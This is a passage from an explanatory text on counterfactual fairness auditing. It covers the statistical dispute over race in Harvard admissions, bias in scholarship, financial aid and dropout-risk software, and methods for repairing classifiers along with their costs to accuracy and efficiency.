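The last two figures are for men who aren't disadvantaged. The first is too small to distinguish from zero. Asian American applicants had much better academic records than white applicants, so a penalty appears only in comparisons of people with similar records. If an auditor regarded academic preparation as a descendant of race and let it change, this advantage would count as part of the total effect, which might be close to zero. Both economists were looking for unequal treatment of similar files, and neither tried to estimate the total effect.

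### Card's estimate

The *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D.* (2018) estimated the average effect of being Asian American at −0.05 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect was slightly positive in three of the six years and slightly negative in the other three. Card testified at the trial that any effect was negligible, Courthouse News reported.

Card reached his result by making a series of changes to Arcidiacono's model. *How to Detect Discrimination*, an article in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine City Journal, lists the main ones. The last row is Card's final figure.

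| Model | Gap between Asian American and white applicants, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No adjustment, all applicants | −2.10 |
| Arcidiacono's preferred model | −1.02 |
| Add athletes, legacies and similar applicants, and model each year separately | −0.79 |
| Add the personal rating | −0.38 |
| Add parents' occupations | −0.19 |
| Card's preferred model | −0.05 |

The gap remains statistically significant after Card adds the personal rating, but not after he then adds parents' occupations. How much each variable changes the gap depends on the order in which he adds them, so the table does not show that occupation matters less than the personal rating. Arcidiacono and colleagues point out that removing only the personal rating from Card's model produces a significant penalty.

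### The personal rating

Harvard's admissions officers gave each applicant a personal rating for qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness, with 1 as the best mark. Excluding athletes, legacies and similar applicants, 21% of white applicants got a 2 or better, compared with 18% of Asian Americans. Differences in the rest of the file do not explain this gap. In Arcidiacono's model, the average Asian American applicant has a 17.8% chance of a 2 or better, which would rise to 21.6% if Harvard had treated the applicant as white.

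Whether to hold the rating fixed depends on which of these causal graphs is right:

- race → personal rating → decision
- race — qualities shown in essays and letters → personal rating → decision

In the first graph, readers give applicants lower ratings because they are Asian American, so a model that holds the rating fixed leaves out the part of the penalty that passes through it. In the second, essays and letters differ between the groups, for whatever reason, and the rating is the only record of that difference in the data. If the model omits the rating, its estimate of the effect of race on the reader wrongly includes the effect of that difference.

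Both graphs could be partly right. Adding the rating to Arcidiacono's model reduces the estimated penalty from 1.02 points to 0.54. If readers' bias accounts for a share $b$ of the unexplained gap in ratings, the penalty is roughly

$$0.54 + 0.48\,b$$

If half the gap is due to bias, the penalty would be 0.78 points. Even this rough formula may understate it. If readers mark Asian Americans down, those who still get a 2 probably have better essays and letters than white applicants with a 2. A committee that reads the essays might then favour these Asian American applicants, which would hide part of any other penalty.

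Arcidiacono and colleagues argue for the first graph. In their data, Asian Americans were slightly stronger than white applicants on the recorded characteristics that predict a good personal rating. Alumni interviewers gave high personal ratings to about half of each group. Until the summer before the trial, Harvard's instructions did not tell readers to ignore race in the personal rating.

Card replied that the data omit the essays and the full text of the recommendation letters, both of which influence the rating. He also accused Arcidiacono of inconsistency. The same kind of model finds an unexplained advantage for Asian Americans in the academic and extracurricular ratings, which Arcidiacono attributed to unrecorded strengths rather than bias in their favour.

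The online appendices to *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* answer this by comparing models with few and many controls. With more controls, the advantage in the academic rating shrinks from 0.61 to 0.14, which suggests that more information would shrink it further. The penalty in the personal rating stays roughly the same. It is 0.35 with few controls, and with many it is 0.40 for men who aren't disadvantaged and about 0.35 when women are included. This difference is a good reason to treat the two ratings differently.

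But the penalty in the rating of the first teacher's letter also grows, from 0.05 to about 0.15. Harvard's readers may have marked the letters unfairly, or teachers may have written less warmly about Asian American students. If teachers did, their letters would also have lowered the personal rating without any bias among Harvard's staff.

Card also tried keeping the ratings in the model but removing the effect of race from them. He replaced each applicant's academic, extracurricular and personal ratings with the ones that Arcidiacono's equations predicted with their race terms set to zero, and found no significant penalty. This resembles the calculation of a path-specific effect, but a predicted rating contains only information already in the data, so it omits whatever the admissions reader learned from the essay, which was Card's reason for using the rating.

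### Athletes, legacies and similar applicants

Harvard gave large advantages to recruited athletes, children of alumni (legacies), people on the dean's or director's interest lists, and children of faculty and staff. These priority applicants made up about 5% of the pool but 30% of those admitted. Arcidiacono left them out of his preferred model, while Card included them and added terms for their status.

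Card argued that all applicants went through the same process, and that an analyst who excludes groups with no penalty will tend to find a penalty among the rest. In his model, Asian American legacies had a chance of admission 3.12 percentage points higher than comparable white legacies. The judge, Allison Burroughs, had a similar doubt. She asked Arcidiacono, if Harvard was discriminating against a group, "wouldn't you expect them to be discriminated against across the ..."

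Arcidiacono and colleagues answer that bias need not affect everyone the same way, and that a tie to Harvard may help an applicant overcome a stereotype. They also found that academic and extracurricular ratings counted for less among priority applicants, so a single equation describes neither group accurately. The causal dispute is about whether priority status changes how strongly other factors affect the decision. If it does, a model needs separate weights for the two groups, and an auditor interested in the 97% of Asian American applicants without priority status can fit a model to them alone.

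The choice makes little difference to the estimate for those applicants. In the model without priority applicants, their admission rate would rise from 5.2% to 6.2% if Harvard treated them as white. When Arcidiacono and colleagues added every priority group except athletes, the estimated rate was 6.1%.

Both approaches leave out the effect of race through priority status, which may matter more. Harvard admitted 8.0% of all white applicants and 5.9% of all Asian Americans, but outside the priority groups it admitted 4.9% and 5.1%. The entire raw gap therefore comes from the priority groups, to which white applicants belonged more often. Card held priority status fixed and Arcidiacono excluded applicants who had it, so neither counted this as an effect of race. An auditor could count it by including the path from race through legacy status to the decision, but would then have to decide, as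 with Dana's mother, whether the applicant's parents change race too. Arcidiacono and colleagues estimate that ending either legacy or athletic preferences would increase the number of Asian Americans admitted by more than 4%.

### Separate years and parents' jobs

Arcidiacono pooled all six years in one model and let some of the weights vary by year. Card fitted a separate model to each year and averaged the results, because applicants compete only with others in the same year. The pooled model uses over 11,000 admissions to estimate about 350 weights, while each yearly model uses about 2,000 admissions to estimate more than 200. But Card reported that his averaged estimate was slightly more precise than Arcidiacono's estimate.

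The equation for Harvard's admissions decisions may have changed after the lawsuit. In the appendices to *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, every version of the model that excludes priority applicants and is estimated year by year shows a penalty against Asian American applicants in each year except the last. That year's class, the class of 2019, was the only one Harvard selected after the suit began. An average over all six years could therefore understate the effect in the first five and misdescribe it in the sixth.

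A direct-effect model should hold parents' occupations fixed if Harvard considered them and they differ between the groups, but the records are erratic. The number of fathers in low-skill jobs fell from 1,098 in the class of 2014 to 42 the next year, and the number of unemployed fathers fell from 1,300 in the class of 2017 to 5 the next year. Card considered the categories usable within each year, which is another reason he modelled the years separately. Adding occupation and intended career to Arcidiacono's pooled model reduces the penalty from 1.02 points to 0.75, which is still significant.

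The economists also disagreed about how to model the advantage Harvard gave disadvantaged applicants. Arcidiacono let it differ by race, while Card used a single weight for everyone. Disadvantage helped Black and Hispanic applicants less than others, so a single weight understates how much it should have helped Asian Americans, who were more likely than white applicants to be disadvantaged. This makes the estimated penalty against Asian Americans smaller.

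### Qualities missing from the records

Even a model with every recorded variable could be wrong if white applicants had more of some unrecorded quality that Harvard valued. Arcidiacono and colleagues think this unlikely for two reasons. First, their model predicts decisions well, correctly identifying about 64% of admitted applicants in a pool where only 5% get in. Second, Asian Americans were stronger than white applicants on the recorded characteristics, so they were probably stronger on the unrecorded ones too.

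The second reason is only a presumption. The data cover academic work in much more detail than character, and applicants who are strong in one aren't necessarily strong in the other. Card found that white applicants did better on non-academic measures, but his comparison included athletes and legacies. When Arcidiacono and colleagues excluded them, Asian Americans did about as well as white applicants. Card also found small, statistically insignificant positive effects for Asian American women and for Asian Americans from California. He took these as a sign that the gaps reflected unrecorded differences, because bias would probably have affected these large groups too.

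An auditor can estimate how large an unrecorded difference between white and Asian American applicants would have to be to explain the penalty. Suppose a hidden quality adds as much as moving from a 3 to a 2 on the extracurricular rating, which is 1.99 in Arcidiacono's preferred model. Suppose also that it is unrelated to everything in the records and that 20% of Asian American applicants have it. To explain a penalty of 0.466 among applicants with a low chance of admission, about 41% of white applicants would need to have it. Outside the priority groups, the largest white advantage on any of Harvard's ratings was eight percentage points, for athletics. One hidden quality is therefore an unlikely explanation, but several smaller ones could add up, as the personal rating and parents' occupations do in Card's table.

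### How the trial court weighed the models

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts found both approaches defensible and chose between them point by point:

| Choice | Arcidiacono | Card | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | leave out | include | consider both |
| Priority applicants | leave out | include | include |
| Years | pool | separate | separate |
| Effect of disadvantage | varies by race | same for all | varies by race |
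| Parents' occupations, intended career, staff interview | leave out | include | include |

With these choices, the estimated effect of being Asian American on the probability of admission is slightly negative, well under one percentage point, and statistically significant only when the model leaves out the personal rating. The conclusion from the statistics therefore depends on whether to include that rating, the one question on which the court declined to choose a model.

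The court did accept that Asian Americans received lower personal ratings than their recorded characteristics would predict. Harvard had offered no competing model of the rating, and the court wrote that the disparity "has not been fully and satisfactorily explained". It allowed that implicit bias might have had a slight effect, but thought most of the gap probably came from recommendations, high school experiences or real differences between applicants. A footnote limits the inquiry to causes inside Harvard's admissions process and excludes effects of race on the materials Harvard received. The court thus chose which causal paths counted. If an applicant was rejected because a teacher's prejudice produced a weaker letter, the rejection would be an effect of race, but the court did not hold Harvard responsible for effects of that kind.

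The court also relied on testimony from admissions officers that they did not use race in the personal rating and had seen no discrimination. This testimony is relevant to intent, but it is weak evidence against a small average effect, because an officer would have to compare thousands of files to notice that one group received a high rating four percentage points less often than it should have.

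Harvard won on all four counts (Caldera and Franklin, *The Harvard Admissions Lawsuit Decision, Analyzed*, 2019). Harvard Magazine's *Full Report* (2019) quotes the judge as observing that the plaintiff had not presented one application from an Asian American who should have been admitted but was rejected because of an unfair personal rating. Arcidiacono's method could not have identified such an applicant, because it estimates only an average penalty. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023, but that ruling did not decide which economist was right, because the central issue had become whether colleges could consider race at all.

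Harvard's own research office had also modelled admissions. According to the appendices to *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (2022), the office's models included both the personal rating and the priority applicants, as Card preferred, but pooled the years and let the effect of disadvantage vary by race. All of these models showed a significant penalty for Asian Americans, though the applicant pool was somewhat different because it included foreign applicants. The article's three authors all favour the penalty finding, and two of them had worked for the plaintiff, so Harvard's internal results are useful evidence from the other side.

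### Other universities and classifiers

Arcidiacono and colleagues applied the same approach to records from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, which also uses a personal rating. They report no difference between Asian American and white applicants on that rating once the model accounts for the rest of the file. In the appendices, they also report no evidence of discrimination against Asian Americans in admissions there. This suggests that such models do not automatically produce a penalty, although it cannot show what caused the gap at Harvard.

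In a 2020 lawsuit against Yale, the federal government used a simpler comparison. Among the tenth of applicants with the best grades and test scores, Yale admitted 20.2% of white applicants and 14.3% of Asian Americans. At Harvard, the rates were 15.3% and 12.7%. This comparison holds only academic results fixed, so differences in activities, recommendations or legacy status could account for part of the gap.

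Software is easier to audit than human decisions in one respect, because all its inputs are on file and no unrecorded quality can influence its score. But if a person assigned one of those inputs, the same dispute can arise as over the personal rating. Suppose a college trained a classifier on Harvard's decisions, leaving out race but keeping the personal rating. If Arcidiacono and colleagues are right that readers' bias lowered the rating, nearly half of the one-point penalty could remain in the classifier's decisions, and changing the race on the form would not reveal it.

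## Auditing scholarship and financial aid classifiers

In admissions, an applicant whose race made her family poorer is usually at a disadvantage, for example because of a lower test score. In financial aid, poverty can also count in her favor. If she were white, she might have better grades but a smaller chance of an award. An auditor has to decide, based on the purpose of the award, whether to treat that difference as a fault in the software.

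### Awards meant to raise enrolment

*Evaluating the Impact of Entrance Awards on Yield Rates Using Machine Learning* (Ondrus and De, 2025) describes merit awards as a frequently used way to raise yield, the share of admitted students who enrol. Brookings' *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education* (2021) reported that at least 700 American institutions were buying enrolment software. A model trained on past applicants first predicts how likely each admitted student is to enrol at a given price. Its inputs can include grades, test scores, family finances, home address, demographic information and the share of the college's emails that the applicant read. Staff or an optimisation algorithm then compares ways of distributing the money and picks the one with the best predicted result, often the most students or the most tuition.

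Race can affect such an award even if the applicant and the twin have identical grades. If $p(s)$ is a student's chance of enrolling with an award of $s$ dollars and $t$ is the tuition, the college's expected revenue from that student is

$$R(s) = p(s)\,(t - s)$$

A college might charge \$20,000 in tuition and use software to offer \$5,000 awards when they raise expected revenue. The award would raise a Black applicant's chance of enrolling from 20% to 24%, but expected revenue would fall from \$4,000 to \$3,600, so the software offers her nothing. Her white twin's family has more savings, and \$5,000 is enough to make the college affordable. The award would raise the twin's chance from 20% to 30% and expected revenue to \$4,500, so the twin gets it. Brookings warns that Black applicants could receive less aid in this way because they have greater need, but adds that the data to confirm it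 are not public.

An auditor of this software needs two counterfactuals: the applicant's file under another race, and her response to an award she was never offered. Past records can be misleading about the second. If a college gave its largest awards to students with many other offers, those students may have enrolled less often, and a model trained on these records could wrongly predict that money has little effect on enrollment.

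Phan, Wright and Decent (2022), in *Optimizing Financial Aid Allocation to Improve Access and Affordability to Higher Education*, describe a method for allocating financial aid at the University of Memphis. The university bases merit awards on test scores and high school grades, and need awards on the expected family contribution, an estimate of what the family can pay, taken from the federal aid form. Students with the same residency and academic profile get the same merit offer, and those with the same residency and need get the same need offer. A model predicts enrolment from 94 features, and an optimiser uses the predictions to adjust the award amounts for everyone.

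Phan and colleagues left out demographic variables to avoid bias. The features still include family income, the distance to the university and its competitors, and how many admitted students from the applicant's high school had enrolled over the previous five years. Any of these can differ by race. If an auditor changes one applicant's file and looks up the new award, they test only the finished schedule. Race may also have influenced the schedule itself, if the optimiser cut awards in a range of scores where many Black applicants fell and few responded to aid. To detect this, the auditor would have to replace all the Black applicants with their twins and run the optimiser again.

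### Software that scores applications

Other software evaluates the applications themselves. For instance, *A data-driven approach in predicting scholarship grants of a local government unit* compares five kinds of model for predicting scholarship grants in the Philippines and finds that logistic regression performs best overall. Like GRADE, a model trained to predict past awards can learn any bias in them.

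Such a score can award points for close substitutes for race. Jaquette and Salazar (2026) study the filters colleges use when they buy lists of prospective students, and call some of them "racialized inputs", meaning inputs correlated with race because disadvantaged racial groups have historically been excluded from them. Advanced courses would be a racialized input to the score if Black students had less access to them.

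Essays can also reveal demographic information. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that a language model could partly infer writers' first language from their essays. The model's scoring error increased for non-native speakers of English when it correctly identified them as non-native. First language is not race, but a scholarship scorer with this problem could treat applicants from immigrant families differently even if it never received their names.

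The closest published test of aid decisions by language models uses charity appeals. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) contains 75 templates for requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, and varies the names to signal four racial groups and two genders. Fourteen models rated requests one at a time, ranked several side by side, or divided \$10,000 among them. The models favoured minority applicants when rating but penalised some minority groups when ranking.

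When the requests in a prompt differed only in the names, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally, and the racial gap was \$36. Lukk also disguised the test by giving each name a different story and rotating the names across stories, which raised the gap to \$121. An equal share among four applicants would be \$2,500, so even the larger gap is about 5% of a share. The reason an applicant gave for needing money, such as a layoff or drinking, mattered far more than the name.

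Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and found no statistically reliable effect in any of their 36 planned comparisons, but the reversal recurred, at least in direction, with Lukk's original aid requests. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured. An auditor of a scholarship scorer should therefore use the college's own format, shuffle the order of applicants, and avoid sets of files that are obviously a test.

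A model may also score applicants lower for being poor. In the Common App study, models favoured applicants with fee waivers, but *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite in graduation planning. When the models had little other information, they rated low-income students 0.59 points lower than students with no stated background, and affluent students 0.39 points higher, on a four-point scale. A need-based scholarship scorer with that tendency would penalise the students the award is meant to help.

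### Risk scores that direct support

Colleges also predict which of their current students will drop out, and may use the predictions to direct advice or money. More than 500 universities used one such product, EAB's Navigate. Todd Feathers of the news site The Markup reported that EAB trained each university's model on two to ten or more years of its own students' outcomes. At nearly all the universities examined, the models used race as an input, in several cases as a "high impact predictor". According to *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021), the software rated Black students high risk at two to four times the rate of white students. Advisers could see how a student's predicted risk would fall in an easier major.

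Administrators at Texas A&M had not known that the model used race, and the university asked EAB for a version without it. Iris Palmer of the think tank New America told The Markup that removing race might not solve the problem, because postcode, high school and family income together can predict it. A study cited in *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) supports her. At another large research university, racial disparities in dropout predictions largely persisted whether or not the models used sensitive attributes.

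Gándara and colleagues trained their own models on a national survey that followed American students from tenth grade in 2002. They used 27 common predictors, including grades, family background and features of the high school, to predict which students at four-year colleges would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. The models were right about 77% of the time. The table shows one model's errors. That model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

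| Wrong prediction | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, among students who graduated | 6% | 19% | 21% | 12% |
| Success, among students who did not | 73% | 33% | 28% | 65% |

Whether these errors hurt Black students depends on what the college does with the prediction. If it gives scholarships to students it expects to graduate, it would wrongly pass over Black graduates more often than white ones (first row). If it gives emergency grants to students it expects to fail, 65% of white students who went on to fail would miss help they needed, but only 33% of Black ones would (second row). *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025) makes the same distinction between denying access and directing support.

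An auditor therefore has to find out which output benefits the student before counting flips in either direction. A twin who moves from high risk to low risk might gain a scholarship or lose a tutor. The table can't show those flips because it compares error rates between groups.

### When hardship earns points

A hypothetical scholarship goes to everyone whose merit points and need points add up to at least 108. Need points rise as family income falls. Simone, who is Black, has 70 merit points and 40 need points, so she wins with 110. In the auditor's causal model, race lowered both her family's income and her academic results. Under that model, if she were white, she would have 78 merit points but only 28 need points, and would lose with 106.

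| What changes | Merit | Need | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Simone's own file) | 70 | 40 | 110 | wins |
| Merit only | 78 | 40 | 118 | wins |
| Need only | 70 | 28 | 98 | loses |
| Both | 78 | 28 | 106 | loses |

On the total effect, the software fails counterfactual fairness because Simone and her twin get different decisions. But the difference favors the poorer of the two, which is the purpose of a need-based award. The foundation can instead treat the effect of race on need points through income as legitimate. The auditor then keeps Simone's need points at 40 and changes only her merit, which gives the twin 118 points, so both win the award and the decision doesn't change.

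A total-effect audit can also miss a complaint. Andre, another Black applicant, has 65 points for merit and 40 for need, and loses with 105. His white twin would have 73 and 28, a total of 101, and would also lose, so the software passes in his case. But if the auditor holds need at 40, the twin has 113 points and wins. Andre may have lost the award because of his race, but the total-effect audit misses this because his extra need points offset the damage to his merit score. The same audit flags the case of the applicant who got the award.

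An auditor who holds need fixed must choose between fixing only Andre's need points and fixing his family's income, because income also affects merit by paying for tutoring and houses near good schools. Suppose 6 of the 8 merit points Andre lost because of race were lost through income. If the auditor fixes only his need points, his twin still gains all 8 merit points and wins. If the auditor fixes income, the twin gains just 2, reaches 107 and loses. The foundation has to say whether it accepts the effect of race through income on both scores or only on need points. Changing Andre's race but not his parents' would also leave the family's income unchanged, just as changing only Dana's race left her family's savings unchanged.

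The need score may be inaccurate. Gándara and colleagues note that racial barriers limit both income and the accumulation of wealth. A formula that counts income but not savings would give Andre the same need points as a white applicant whose parents earn as much but have far more savings. If counting savings would raise Andre's need from 40 to 46, his total would be 111 and he would win. An auditor who holds the recorded need fixed can't detect this error.

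A recent method, described in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, needs no causal model. The auditor neutralises inputs that stand in for protected traits and checks whether the decision changes, which requires only the ability to submit files to the software. This would be practical for a scholarship scorer, but income is both a stand-in for race and the basis of the award. If the auditor neutralised Simone's need by setting it to an average of 30, her total would fall to 100 and the method would flag her award. The auditor would have to exempt need, which requires the same value judgement as the causal graph.

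### When one award displaces another

Simone's scholarship had a fixed cut-off, but many funds can pay for only a limited number of awards. Their cut-off falls where the money runs out, so it depends on who else applies.

Say a fund can afford three awards and the five highest scores are 121, 114, 110 (Simone's), 107 and 103. The auditor replaces Simone with her twin, who scores 106 and comes fourth, so the award passes to the applicant with 107. If that applicant had applied elsewhere, the twin would have come third and won. Whether the same two files produce a flip therefore depends on who else applies. To separate a lasting disadvantage from the effect of one year's competition, an auditor can report how often the twin wins across many pools drawn at random from past applicants.

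The race of the applicant with 107 points also matters. If that applicant is Black, replacing Simone changes two people's results, but Simone and the other Black applicants together still receive the same number of awards. If that applicant is white, the replacement moves money between groups. An audit that records only Simone's result would treat the two cases alike. Phan and colleagues point out that merit and need awards also come from the same budget, so a college that raised merit awards to remove a gap could end up taking the money from need awards.

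Limited budgets also disadvantage people who are expensive to help. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) simulates a city that has \$10,000 for rides to court and 10,000 residents with court dates, half of them Black and half white. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. The city can get at most 730 additional people to court, and doing so gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides reduces the number of additional people to 710.

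A college that wants the most enrolments for its money faces a similar choice if Black applicants need larger awards to attend. Its software may favour the white version of an applicant, without using race or misjudging anyone's merit, because that version would enrol for a smaller award. The audit can measure this preference, but the college has to decide how many enrolments it would give up to avoid it.

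### When awards differ in size

A flip rate treats an award as something a student either gets or doesn't. If amounts vary, the auditor also needs a gap in money. With $m_i$ for the applicant's award and $m_i'$ for the twin's,

$$\text{net money gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i' - m_i) \qquad\qquad \text{average size of gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert m_i' - m_i\rvert$$

The second figure prevents one applicant's loss from cancelling another's gain.

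Phan and colleagues give an example of an award schedule. A student with a merit index between 0.25 and 0.5 gets \$2,000, and one between 0.5 and 0.75 gets \$6,000. The need index is the cost of attendance minus the family's expected contribution, the federal Pell grant and the merit award. An index between \$5,000 and \$10,000 brings another \$1,500, and one between \$10,000 and \$20,000 brings \$2,500. Here is how that schedule would treat an invented applicant and her white twin:

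| | Applicant | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Cost after family contribution and Pell grant | \$17,000 | \$14,000 |
| Merit index | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Merit award | \$2,000 | \$6,000 |
| Need index | \$15,000 | \$8,000 |
| Need award | \$2,500 | \$1,500 |
| Total award | \$4,500 | \$7,500 |
| Left to pay or borrow | \$12,500 | \$6,500 |

Both students get an award, so the decision doesn't flip, but the twin gets \$3,000 more despite needing less. If the auditor holds the family's finances at their actual values, the twin's need award rises to \$2,500 and the gap widens to \$4,000. The amount in the last row is worth reporting separately because it determines whether the student can afford to attend. Half of the \$6,000 difference in that row comes from the college's awards and half from the families' finances.

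The flip rate for an applicant pool can leave out nearly all of the gap in aid. Suppose that of 200 Black applicants, 10 get nothing while their twins get \$500, 60 get aid but \$3,000 less than their twins, and the rest get the same amount. The flip rate is 5% and the net gap is \$925 per applicant, but the 10 flips account for less than 3% of that gap.

### The missing audit of a real system

There appears to be no published counterfactual audit of a scholarship system in use. Kim and Kim wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, nobody had investigated counterfactual fairness in education. That overlooks the law school experiments, though those concerned grades rather than scholarships. None of the four datasets Kim and Kim used came from a scholarship programme.

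An auditor would need the files of everyone eligible, including people who got nothing, with their race, schools, parents' income and savings, and separate scores for merit and need. Missing aid forms would be a problem. Phan and colleagues could include only students who had filed the federal aid form, about 67% of the domestic first-year group. If race affects who files, a causal model fitted to those students could produce the wrong counterfactual twins, as it could for law school applicants.

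The auditor would also need the software, the award schedule, the budget and the tie-breaking rule to run both versions of an applicant through the same competition. For awards meant to raise enrolment, the college would have to supply evidence of how aid offers affect students' decisions to enrol. Randomly varied offers would provide the best evidence. Without them, the auditor could compare students just above and just below a merit threshold, who have nearly the same records but different offers.

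Colleges and vendors hold most of this information, and Brookings found that they disclosed little about their data, models or results. The House committee requested an inquiry from the Government Accountability Office, which may at least establish which systems there are to audit.

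## Correcting a classifier that fails, and what correction costs

A college whose software fails an audit can retrain it, adjust its scores or stop using it. Researchers have proposed several ways to make a predictor counterfactually fair, though these usually make it less accurate. Critics argue that enforcing the criterion may also leave a college with fewer graduates and a less diverse class than it could have had.

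### Repairing the software

The simplest repair is to use only facts that race does not affect. In Alicia's case nothing would be left, since race affected both her grades and her test score.

Kusner and colleagues therefore predict from the applicant's background variables. Their algorithm, FairLearning, needs a causal model and the records of past students, including the outcome to be predicted. It works as follows:

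1. For each past student, draw $m$ possible values of the background variables, each as often as the causal model says it occurs among people with that race and file.
2. Replace the student's record with $m$ copies, each containing one of the draws.
3. Fit a predictor to the enlarged data. Its only inputs are the drawn values and any recorded facts that race does not affect.
4. For a new applicant, draw background values in the same way, run the predictor on each draw and report the average.

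In the earlier honours example, a Black applicant with honours had a 75% chance of strong preparation, so about 75 of every 100 draws would be "strong". If the fitted predictor gives applicants with strong preparation a 70% chance of graduating and those with weak preparation 60%, her score is $0.75 \times 70 + 0.25 \times 60 = 67.5\%$. A white applicant with honours scores 66.7%, because honours were easier for white students to get and so are weaker evidence of preparation.

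Alicia's equations determine her background variables exactly, so no draws are needed. They put her 200 points above the average Black applicant. The college could rank all applicants by how far they are above or below the average for their own race, which amounts to adding 180 points to every Black applicant's total. This would require using each applicant's race, which the law may forbid.

Suppose half the pool is Black and half white, with the spread of scores assumed earlier. Under the original cut-off, the college admits 2% of Black applicants and 22% of white ones. After the repair, it would fill the same number of places by admitting applicants who score at least 167 points above their group's average, about 12% of each group. Alicia would get in, and white applicants with totals between 2,670 and 2,727 would lose their places.

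Another repair keeps the existing predictor and averages its outputs for the applicant and the twin. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, use the formula

$$\hat{Y}_{\text{fair}} = p_a\, f(x, a) + p_{a'}\, f(x', a')$$

where $f$ is the original predictor, $x'$ is the twin's file, and $p_a$ and $p_{a'}$ are the two races' shares of the pool. If a quarter of applicants are Black, Alicia's score becomes $0.25 \times 2{,}580 + 0.75 \times 2{,}760 = 2{,}715$. Her twin's score is the same, because the weights depend on race and not on which of the two files is the real one. This works for any predictor, provided the twin's file is right. If it is wrong, the remaining unfairness is at most as large as the effect that an error of that size in the file can have on the score. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025)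 describes a similar method, by Zuo and colleagues, that combines representations of the two files before making the prediction.

Rosenblatt and Witter prefer a repair that needs no causal model. The college finds each applicant's rank within their racial group and assigns the score at that rank in the whole pool. Alicia is ahead of about 92% of Black applicants, so she gets the score that is higher than about 92% of scores in the whole pool. In their tests, two simple rank-matching methods did better than three existing algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva disputes the comparison, partly because their version of one existing algorithm just left race out of the inputs, which is not what the original method does. Matching ranks is counterfactually fair only if applicants would keep their rank under another race.

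### How much accuracy is lost

Zhou and colleagues prove that averaging gives the most accurate fair predictor possible if the original predictor was as accurate as it could be, the background variables are independent of race, and each file has exactly one possible twin. They also calculate the loss that no fair predictor can avoid. For a numerical outcome such as first-year grades, the average squared error rises by

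$$p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(m_1(U) - m_0(U)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $p$ is one group's share of the pool and $m_1(U)$ and $m_0(U)$ are the average outcomes, under each race, of people with background $U$. Suppose a quarter of students are Black and race lowers a Black student's first-year average by 0.2 points. The squared error then rises by $0.1875 \times 0.04 = 0.0075$. If the typical error had been 0.5 points, it would now be about 0.507. The loss grows with the square of the effect of race, and it is largest when the groups are equal in size.

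Zhou and colleagues tested the averaging method on simulated students generated from a model of the law school records, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained the predictor on twins as well as students, giving each twin the student's actual grades. Their predictor was more accurate and closer to fair than both Zuo's method and a predictor built on background variables. The uncorrected predictor was the most accurate and the least fair. In the original law school experiment, the fair predictors' errors were 5–6% larger than the ordinary predictor's.

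Whether this loss of accuracy matters depends on what the outcome measures. Anthis and Veitch show that, under conditions they consider plausible, the counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate one for a population without the bias. If professors mark Black students 0.2 points too low, the repaired predictor is worse only at predicting unfair marks. But if those students really learn less in the first year because of worse schooling, the college loses information about how they will do.

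### A simulated pool of 100,000 applicants

Nilforoshan and colleagues judge fairness criteria by whom the college would admit and how many students would graduate. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with room for half of them, using the causal graph from Marcus's example. A third of the applicants belong to a disadvantaged group ($A = 1$). Their equations for opportunity, preparation and test score are

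$$E = 1 - A + U_E, \qquad M = E + U_M, \qquad T = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7U_T$$

where the background variables follow standard bell curves. Average test scores work out at 51 in the disadvantaged group and 60 in the other. Graduation depends on preparation and on whether the college admits the student. The college sees only race and the test score.

The simulated college values each admission at the applicant's chance of graduating, plus a bonus $\lambda$ if the applicant is from the disadvantaged group. With $\lambda = 0.25$, it would choose such an applicant over one from outside the group whose chance of graduating was up to 25 percentage points higher. Nilforoshan and colleagues found the best policy that satisfied each of several causal definitions of fairness. The best policy under counterfactual fairness was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50% chance of admission.

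The college could easily improve on that lottery by admitting the top half of each group by test score, which would produce more graduates and leave the racial mix unchanged. It could then lower the cut-off slightly for the disadvantaged group and raise it for the other, and still have both more graduates and more diversity than under the lottery. Anyone who values graduation and gives diversity zero or positive weight would prefer this policy, so economists would call the lottery strongly Pareto dominated.

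Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every possible distribution of applicants and twins, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions are as rare as a dart landing on the exact centre of a board. This is because an efficient policy must use one cut-off for each group, and those cut-offs can satisfy all the separate equalities that the criterion imposes only by coincidence.

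The theorem applies only to people who judge a policy by graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to reject Marcus because of his race might tolerate fewer graduates to avoid it, and the proof does not refute that preference. But it undermines the common argument that the criterion is good for the disadvantaged group as a whole.

### Why the criterion can require a lottery

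The honours example shows how the lottery arises. There are four possible files, and preparation carries over to the twin while luck does not:

| Applicant's file | Chance that the twin has honours |
|---|---|
| Black, honours | 70% |
| Black, no honours | 53% |
| White, honours | 47% |
| White, no honours | 30% |

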